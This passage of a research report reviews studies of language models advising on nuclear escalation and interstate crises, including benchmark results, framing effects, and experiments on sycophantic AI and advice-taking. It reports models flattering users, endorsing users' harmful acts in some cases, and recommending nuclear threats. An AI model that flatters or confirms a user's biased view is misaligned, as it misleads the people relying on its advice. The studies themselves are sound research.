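*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Of its 151 scenarios, 76 concerned escalation by a nuclear-armed state and the rest concerned arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Changing the country and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force.

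On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea, 20 per cent when advising Pakistan and 10 per cent when advising the United States, the lowest rate of the nine countries. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its responses. In the 2025 benchmark, by contrast, the United States was among the countries most likely to receive forceful advice. Both results can be right, because the models and options were different, but together they are evidence against a general rule that models give their most aggressive advice to Western countries.

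Some differences between countries may be appropriate. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. When the researchers read a sample of 136 responses, a quarter of those advising China mentioned this promise. The researchers therefore avoid calling the differences bias. An adviser that ignored such policies would be less useful, but one that relied on them too heavily might miss a policy change in a crisis.

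Neither benchmark tests whether a model rates the same troop movement as more threatening when North Korea makes it than when India does. The closest evidence Jensen and colleagues cite is an evaluation based on United Nations Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. If that preference carried over to explanations of troop movements, it could make a model too suspicious of Russia and too trusting of its opponents.

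### Asking the same question again

Models can also change their advice when the countries stay the same. Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Max Lamparth studied this in 2024 by letting models answer in their own words in a simulated military crisis. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, rewording a prompt changed the models' decisions, and so did running the same prompt again. Newer models were similarly inconsistent on the nuclear benchmark's multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often each model's five answers to an escalation prompt agreed.

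| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight | 43% | 24% |

The researchers shuffled the options each time, so a preference for certain positions in the list, such as the first, could have caused some of the disagreement. It probably caused little, because the models chose each of the five positions between 17 and 23 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected without such a preference.

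If two officials typed the same question, a model could therefore advise one to make a nuclear threat and the other to respond conventionally. Extreme swings were less common, with only 11 per cent of prompts producing a nuclear option in some responses and no escalation at all in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its responses.

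An official who asked several times would at least see that the model's advice is unstable, although five matching answers from one model are not independent confirmation. Human advisers disagree too, and the benchmark includes no human answers, so it cannot show whether officials would get steadier advice from their staff.

The language of a prompt can also matter. Jensen and colleagues report that in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, the experiment that kept nine rounds of crisis history fixed, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

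### Adding pressure to the question

The nuclear benchmark also tested two added sentences, one describing the crisis as a danger to the state's survival and the other raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the second sentence mentioned a strategic strike, nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. When it mentioned a smaller, tactical strike, only DeepSeek's choices changed significantly, by 5.4 points.

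These effects are smaller than the 21-point gap between North Korea and the United States. They also reflect more than framing, because a threat to the state's survival is a new fact about the crisis, and a sensible human adviser might respond to it too. The sentence about a nuclear strike is closer to a pure change of wording, since a strike was already one of the options, but the researchers always added the two sentences together.

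A much larger effect appeared in a game about the American campaign to acquire Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each round, every player chose one of eight actions, four of which counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave or weaken an alliance. Unlike in a single-question test, an early change in behaviour could affect later rounds.

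Some games used a neutral briefing, while others used one that emphasised possible American coercion or Greenland's right to self-determination under international law. In the English-language games, escalation made up 10.7 per cent of actions with the neutral briefing, 28.6 per cent with the coercion briefing and 10.9 per cent with the legal one. All eight models escalated more with the coercion briefing. On an index that combined escalation with broken commitments and violations of international norms, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose least, by 0.015, and Kimi K2.6's rose most, by 0.183.

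The size of the increase is uncertain because some of the games may not have come from a real model. Adl and Williams classify 317 of the 2,572 English-language games as the output of a stand-in program that imitated a model, and another 70 as uncertain. Their main sample includes all 387, about 15 per cent of the total. None of the Danish or Chinese games was confirmed to come from a real model, so the study cannot show whether language affected the results.

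The escalation rate also pools the six players, so a Danish military build-up in response to a threat counts the same as an American one meant to make the threat credible. The increase could therefore include reasonable preparations by the weaker side as well as needless aggression. It still suggests a practical risk that an official who begins with a paragraph about a rival's possible coercion will get more forceful advice than one who begins with the law, even if both go on to describe the same events.

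Hostile cues do not always have this effect. Adl and Williams instructed the model playing Russia to act as a spoiler, a player who benefits from divisions in NATO. They expected more escalation in those games, but it was lower, at 16.1 per cent compared with 22.2 per cent. They suggest that a visible troublemaker may have made the other players more restrained, but they did not test this.

### Which facts move a model towards war

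An official who consults a model also chooses which facts to include. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) measured the effect of seven facts on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, using a conjoint experiment, which varies several features at once to separate their effects. The model played the leader of a nuclear-armed country and gave a score from 0 to 100 for ordering an invasion within a month. There were five scenarios, including a preemptive war and an attack on a self-governing island. Each fact had a high and a low version, which gave 128 combinations per scenario. The model scored every combination 100 times, for a total of 64,000 scores.

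The average score was 35. The table gives the average change when each fact switched from its low version to its high one.

| Fact in the briefing | Change in the invasion score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support of 65% instead of 25% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory at least 70% instead of at most 30% | +22.9 |
| Universal instead of limited international condemnation | −8.9 |
| At least 10,000 military deaths instead of at most 1,000 | −7.6 |
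| Economic loss of at least 5% of GDP instead of at most 2% | −6.5 |
| At least 10,000 civilian deaths instead of at most 5,000 | −5.7 |
| Opportunity closing soon instead of stable for a year | +1.1 |

Domestic support had the largest effect, so an official who mentioned a favourable opinion poll could make the advice much more warlike without adding any information about the rival. But the ranking of effects depends partly on the values chosen. Civilian deaths only doubled between the two versions of the prompt, while military deaths rose at least tenfold, so the smaller effect of civilian deaths does not show that the model gave them less weight.

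Chupilkin repeated one scenario, a war over a sphere of influence, with four other models. Average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Domestic support raised every model's score, but other effects varied between models. A closing opportunity added 19 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost nothing for GPT-4o-mini, while a high chance of victory lowered Claude's score by 8 points. A warning that time is running out, which is common in a real crisis, could therefore change one model's advice a great deal and another's hardly at all.

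GPT-4o-mini gave its highest average score, 43, in the scenario where a partner asks for help against an invasion, but the question in that scenario contained a mistake. All five scenarios ended by asking whether to invade Country B, and in this one Country B was the partner. The model probably took the question to be about defending Country B, so this score is hard to compare with the others.

### Asking a model about motives

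These four studies test what a model advises a country to do, not how it explains a rival's actions. A model can recommend force without attributing hostility to the rival, for example because the rival is weak and victory looks easy. Payne's nuclear tournament came closer, because models had to forecast a rival's next move. To test directly for hostile attribution, the tendency to see hostile intent where there is none, researchers would fix each rival state's motives in advance and then ask models to explain its ambiguous acts. No such test seems to have been published.

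A related experiment concerns colleagues instead of states. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. When the doctor reported the fraud, all ten models in their comparison gave lower ratings than people did to the idea that he wanted to harm or embarrass the colleague.

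The researchers also tested Google's Gemma 4 12B on a similar story about an insurance employee named Stephan, and asked it to explain his motives in its own words. Depending on what Stephan did, between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of human participants mentioned a wish to harm his colleagues, but Gemma mentioned one in at most 1 per cent of its answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. When they instead added a neutral sentence about moving an armchair, it was 7 per cent or less.

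Gemma may have detected malice but learned not to mention it. To check, Wu and Shi compared its ratings of the doctor with signals inside the model that tracked each motive. For intent to harm, the ratings and signals did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that Gemma had detected malice it left out of its ratings. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the internal signals.

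If models judged states the same way, they would explain a rival's behaviour more charitably than people do, unless the prompt mentioned a grievance. That would reduce needless suspicion in some cases and increase the risk of deterrence failure in others. However, judgements about a whistleblower are a poor guide to judgements about a rival army, because most people probably see reporting fraud as admirable. The human participants also never read the sentence about the grudge, so the experiment cannot show whether Gemma reacted to it more strongly than people would.

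A model's assessment of a statement may also depend on who is said to have made it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a text supporting Taiwan's sovereignty was 23 per cent lower when the prompt attributed the text to a Chinese person than when it named no author. For the war in Gaza, attribution changed agreement by less than 2 per cent. The Taiwan result resembles reactive devaluation, people's tendency to value an offer less because a rival made it. This strengthens the case for leaving out the rival's name when asking a model to assess an offer.

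### One troop movement, two questions

In a hypothetical case, satellite images show several of a rival's brigades moving towards the border. Two officials paste the same report of this into a model. One asks, "Why is the rival preparing to attack?" and the other asks, "What could explain this movement?"

The question about an attack assumes that the movement is preparation for one. A model that accepts this can only suggest motives for attacking, such as a territorial claim, trouble at home or a belief that time is short. It would leave out other explanations for the movement, such as an exercise, a routine rotation of troops or fear of the official's own army. A careful model might reply that the images do not prove that an attack is planned, but the official would then be relying on the model to correct the question.

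A researcher could measure the damage by asking a model about 100 troop movements by aggressive rivals and 100 by defensive ones. The numbers in the table are invented. The last column shows how far an official who initially sees a 30 per cent chance that the rival is aggressive should revise that estimate after an answer that points to an attack.

| Question | Answers pointing to an attack, aggressive rivals | Answers pointing to an attack, defensive rivals | Justified belief after such an answer |
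|---|---|---|---|
| "Why is the rival preparing to attack?" | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 30% |
| "What could explain this movement?" | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 46% |
| "Why is the rival holding an exercise?" | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 30% |

The two loaded questions are equally uninformative, although the one about an exercise would produce calmer answers. Only the open question gives answers that depend on the rival. If such an answer did not point to an attack, the official's belief that an attack is coming should fall to about 20 per cent.

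Even the open question may only produce a list of possibilities, and a worried official can pick the attack from it. CSIS recommends training national security staff to ask precise, logically structured questions, but a precise question can still assume an attack, as "Why is the rival preparing to attack?" does. Adl and Williams cite work by Salnikov and colleagues in which telling the model to be unbiased could increase geopolitical bias. An official who fears an attack could instead ask which further reports would be likely if the rival were preparing one and unlikely if it were not.

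## Experiments on sycophancy: what agreeable AI does to people in a conflict

An official who asks an AI why a rival is preparing to attack reveals a belief that an attack is coming, and a sycophantic model may repeat that belief as advice. Prompt tests measure only the model's answer, but several experiments have also measured what people think and intend after talking to an agreeable model. Most of these experiments concern personal quarrels.

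### How training on approval can produce agreement

After training a language model to predict text, developers commonly adjust it through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes the usual procedure. People compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

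If the people comparing answers favour agreement, the reward model learns to score agreeable answers higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this makes a language model more sycophantic than it was before training. In this analysis, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e* to the power *βr*, where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

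A hypothetical example shows how training can amplify raters' mild preference for agreement. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief in 30 of 100 answers, and raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one in 60 of 100 comparisons. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power *β*. The model then agrees in 39 of 100 answers when *β* is 1, and in 59 when *β* is 3.

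Training on human feedback does not always make a model more sycophantic. If the model never agrees with a user's false belief, training has no agreeing answers to reinforce. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Raters cannot look up a rival government's intentions the way they can look up a fact, so agreement may count for more when they judge answers about motives.

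Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person shares the mistaken belief. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) challenges the training explanation by measuring sycophancy at successive stages of training.

Users may encourage sycophancy by choosing models that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

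Users' demand for agreeable AI has a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic, with one instructed to be more so. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Commercial pressure may therefore keep chatbots about as agreeable as they are now without making them much more so.

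### Advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, found sycophancy in all 11 models it tested and also measured its effect on people. It first compared the models' responses with people's and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time and the models did so 48 per cent more. The article's wording could mean that the models' rate was about 58 per cent or about 87 per cent. Its chart labels each model's bar with the difference from the human rate, which suggests the higher figure.

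The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had voted against the poster, but the models still sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of cases. Both rates exclude answers that took no clear side. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the harmful statements, so it endorsed about one in ten of the full set.

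Cheng and colleagues then tested what effect such answers have in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in one of four disputes from the forum. Readers had blamed that person, but GPT-4o had taken their side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions, and wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. They then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI.

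In the third experiment, 800 participants each recalled a dispute from their own life and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. The table shows how sycophantic advice changed the ratings compared with critical advice, in points on a seven-point scale, with the approximate percentage change in brackets.

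| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, where people knew the dispute at first hand, but even these were unlikely to be due to chance. In their messages to the other person, 75 per cent of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those given sycophantic advice. This may be because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

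Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies: they rated their quality 9 to 15 per cent higher, trusted the model 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Many described an agreeable model as "objective" or "fair". The advice had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective, which would be a problem for an official who consults AI to escape office politics.

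Participants trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but the reply changed their judgement of the dispute by about the same amount either way. An equally agreeable human adviser might therefore do as much harm. On this evidence, the case against AI advisers depends on how much more often they agree with users than human advisers do.

Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic advice with critical advice and had no group without advice. They left out a neutral model because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Sycophantic advice may have made people more stubborn, critical advice may have made them more conciliatory, or both. To the extent that critical advice caused the difference between the groups, the experiments are also evidence that AI can calm a conflict.

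People who feel less in the right have not necessarily judged the dispute correctly. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) explains that the live chat deliberately used ambiguous conflicts in which either party could have a reasonable case, so some of the people whom the critical model persuaded to apologise may have had little to apologise for.

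An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people did include a neutral model. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic model did not blame the other person significantly more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and they were no less able to take the other person's perspective. This experiment and the study in *Science* used different measures, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that part of the large effect in *Science* came from the criticism in the comparison group. It is still unclear whether agreement makes people think worse of an opponent, the effect that matters most for a spiral.

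### Examples chosen to fit a guess

A model can also mislead without stating anything false, by choosing true examples that fit what the user already believes. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University tested this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), using a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence. Most people in such puzzles guess a rule that is too narrow, such as even numbers that rise by two. The actual rule was only that all three numbers had to be even.

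In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received another sequence from a chatbot. Some chatbots had instructions to give sequences that fitted or contradicted the guess. Another gave random sequences of even numbers, whatever the guess. The default version, GPT-5.1, had no instructions on how to choose sequences.

| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
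|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm the user's guess. People became more confident, but hardly any found the rule. A fifth version, told to make users feel intelligent and correct, did slightly better, with 11.8 per cent of users finding the rule.

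Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly rational person would be misled in this way if they mistook the chosen examples for random ones. Suppose that the sequences use only even numbers up to 20. Eight sequences fit the narrow rule, that each number is two more than the last, and 1,000 fit the broad rule, that all three numbers are even, if repeats count. A random draw is therefore 125 times as likely to produce 8, 10, 12 under the narrow rule as under the broad one, and someone who sees it should become much more confident in the narrow rule. But if the chatbot picked 8, 10, 12 because it fitted the person's guess, it is no evidence for the narrow rule over the broad one.

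For an official who suspects an attack, the equivalent would be a list of past military build-ups that ended in invasion. Even if every case were accurate, the official would not learn how often build-ups end without an invasion unless the model also listed those cases.

The puzzle exaggerates what a better adviser could do, because its random examples came from a true rule that the experimenters knew, and nobody can draw random examples of a rival's intentions. Batista and Griffiths also had no group that worked without a chatbot, so they cannot say whether the default model was worse than thinking alone. The size of the fall in confidence is less certain because 16 per cent of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose examples fitted their guess.

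### When agreeable advice pulls people together

Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without AI, and their results are the best evidence against the idea that sycophantic advice makes people more extreme. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts, tax calculations and games with other players. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes.

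The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning, but it still drew opposing groups closer together. Without AI, the choices of people leaning in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was about a fifth smaller. With the more sycophantic chatbot, which favoured the user's leaning in 77 per cent of its considerations, the gap was about the same as without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

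Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn from the advice while allowing for its slant toward their own view. If a model usually gives five supporting arguments out of eight whatever the user believes, getting five is no reason to become more confident, but getting only four is a reason to reconsider. The chatbot also supplied useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations.

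This difference in information may explain why Batista and Griffiths got a worse result. In the number puzzle, a sycophantic chatbot could offer only examples, and it chose them to fit the guess. In the economic tasks, it could also explain a tax schedule or point out a forgotten risk. Questions about a rival fall between these cases, because a model may have a lot of information about an army's past exercises but none about what its government decided yesterday.

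Four of the 30 tasks were strategic, including a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people must each decide whether to cooperate. The chatbot's effect did not differ significantly between strategic and other tasks. But the other player was an anonymous stranger with no history of threats, and the instructions listed all the payoffs. Convergence also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two officials who start from opposite readings of a troop movement could move closer together and still both be wrong.

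### Hearing the other side from a chatbot

Some researchers have instead used AI to represent an opponent. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, ran five experiments in which American Democrats and Republicans could talk to a chatbot playing a typical supporter of the other party. People found this much easier to accept than a real conversation. They would spend nearly ten minutes thinking about their own death to avoid three minutes with a live opponent, but only five to avoid the chatbot.

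In an experiment with 500 people, beliefs about the other party's environmental views became more accurate by 0.39 points on a five-point scale after ten minutes of conversation with a chatbot. Democrats gained most, because they had greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about the environment. The chatbot also underestimated Republicans, putting their support for green consumption at 3.1 out of 5 when the actual average was 3.7, but Democrats' own guesses were further off. An inaccurate adviser can therefore still improve a person's picture of an opponent, as long as it is less wrong than the person. This experiment had no control group, so the accuracy gain is less certain than the results on hostility.

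Those results come from comparisons with control groups. Democrats who had talked to a simulated Republican rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. After a chat about immigration, 67 per cent of participants chose to talk to a real opponent instead of reflecting on death, compared with 61 per cent of a control group. In another experiment, though, a gain in warmth of nearly 10 points had shrunk a week later to about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

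*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) compared chatbots that played political opponents with one that played an agreeable member of the user's own party, which is a fair stand-in for a sycophantic ally. Partisan hostility was 11 per cent lower among people who had talked to an opponent who agreed with them. Even talking to an opponent who disagreed reduced hostility. Neither conversation brought the two parties closer on the issues, so a less hostile view of an opponent did not require concessions.

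An official could do the equivalent by asking a model to argue as the rival's defence minister would. The benefit depends on whether the model's portrayal is more accurate than the official's own view. Surveys can show what Republicans think, but no survey covers a rival's war cabinet. A portrayal that makes the rival too rational, as ChatGPT's portrayal of Russia did in the George Mason game, could mislead the official.

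Few trials compare AI with a human helper in this role. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) measured whether students felt ready to understand the other side after preparing for a simulated dispute between roommates. Only 20 students talked to an AI and 18 to a person, so the study could detect only a very large difference. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) has a more useful design, in which people in a dispute get an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. But an official who consults a chatbot gives it only one side's account, unlike a mediator, who hears from both parties.

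### How sycophantic the models of late 2026 are

So far, sycophancy has not grown as models have improved. Early research had suggested that it might, because larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Astra and other leading models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but there has been no significant trend in either direction since 2024.

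Developers have reported progress on particular kinds of sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their lives. An automatic classifier judged 9 per cent of them sycophantic, but 25 per cent of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained newer models on artificial relationship problems. In a difficult test that made models continue conversations that had already gone wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic on relationship questions about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic also says sycophancy is "markedly improved" in the later Sonnet 5, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

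These figures are compatible because they measure different things. A model can favour the user slightly in nearly every answer and still rarely flatter anyone outright. In advice about rivals, the slight bias may be harder to notice than outright flattery.

Results for a model may not hold for a government's version of it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared four models in their consumer apps with the same models accessed through the developer interface. An agency that builds its own tool would need to test that tool.

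### From personal quarrels to rival states

When an official asks an AI model about a rival, as when a person asks about a former partner, the model has only one side's account and the other party is not there to object. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes agreed, from the user's account alone, that the other person was in the wrong. Users could also get it to agree by pushing back, and its sycophancy rate was 18 per cent in conversations where they did so, compared with 9 per cent in those where they did not. An intelligence summary is more careful than an angry message about a partner, but it still comes from one side, and an official who dislikes a calm answer can push back too.

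Governments in a security dilemma can also feel that they are in the right, as when Acheson took objections to NATO as a sign of guilt. A model that strengthens a government's belief in its own good intentions could encourage the same inference, even without describing the rival as hostile. This effect is plausible but untested, and Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that agreement did not increase blame is some evidence against it.

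The results on willingness to repair a relationship apply less well to conflicts between states. Apologizing to a friend usually involves little sacrifice, and the friend seldom plans to exploit the apology, whereas an aggressive state may well exploit a concession.

Governments have safeguards that most people with a personal problem lack. A colleague may challenge an official's reading, and satellite images or diplomatic reports may contradict it. These checks work only if officials still use them. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 592 people, those who had talked to a sycophantic model felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough than those who had talked to a neutral one. If officials react the same way, an agreeable answer could discourage them from calling a colleague who would have corrected it.

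Experience with AI may help people resist sycophancy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after a chat than less frequent users did, perhaps because they had learned to discount flattery. Warning labels look less promising. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a paper by Ibrahim and others which, according to its title, found that labels changed how people saw sycophantic AI "but not its influence". Training people to question a model might do more than a label, but these experiments did not test such training on officials.

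High stakes could make people either less or more susceptible to sycophantic AI. An official who will have to defend a recommendation has more reason to check it than a volunteer in a five-minute study, but is also more likely to be frightened and to want confirmation. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested how six commercial models respond when distressed people seek approval for a hasty decision. Claude Opus became more cautious, while the other five did not. In a crisis, the choice of model could therefore determine whether the AI cautions or encourages a frightened official.

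## Experiments on advice-taking: whether people follow AI more than human advisers

An AI model's biased reading of a rival does harm only if somebody acts on it, so the argument that AI worsens escalation spirals depends partly on how much weight people give to AI advice compared with advice from a person. Researchers have studied this mainly with tasks that have a known right answer, such as identifying an aircraft or choosing an investment.

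### Overriding a machine, rightly and wrongly

In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as a case of algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

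Following a machine can be just as deadly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The Patriot missile's automated system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles made errors, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to the accidents.

Overriding a machine is sometimes right. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed an incoming American nuclear attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. The crew of the Vincennes also overrode a machine, but theirs had given them correct, reassuring information. Whether following AI more often worsens spirals therefore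 depends on what the AI advises.

### Identifying an aircraft with advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested reliance on advice in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more under time pressure. In about nine rounds out of ten, an adviser then gave its identification, and participants could keep or change their answer.

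The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested and trained, and whether its advice was right. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They switched most often when the adviser was human and well tested. When the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often if it was an AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst who is still learning.

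Reliance on AI also varied with what people knew about it. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20 per cent at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25 per cent in the middle, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts rely on it more appropriately. But these rates include switches to correct advice, so a lower rate does not necessarily show better judgement. The estimate for the top of the index is also based on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 and the highest scores reached 0.9.

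Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer after AI advice* | 6.5% | 12.1% |
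| Changed answer after human advice* | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser* | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing* | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

*\*Kahn and colleagues do not specify which rounds these rates cover.*

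The rates marked with an asterisk are about half as high as they should be if they cover every round with advice. Cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of the 2,072 rounds in which they received advice, but no type of adviser has a rate above 9 per cent. The asterisked rates may leave out some rounds or some switches. They are still useful for comparing advisers, but they are a poor measure of how often cadets follow advice.

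Even the higher rates understate the influence of advice, because people have no reason to switch when the adviser agrees with them. Since the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, it should have contradicted participants in about half of all rounds. If people switched only when contradicted, cadets switched in roughly 28 per cent of disagreements and the public in 46 per cent. In another experiment, reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants reversed their choices in 29.5 per cent of the rounds where a person or an algorithm disagreed with them, but in only 11 per cent of all rounds.

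The cadets gave almost the same weight to AI and human advice, and the difference of 0.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. But the margin of error is about 2 points even if the rates cover every round with advice, so the study can't rule out that cadets are a third more likely to follow an AI than a person.

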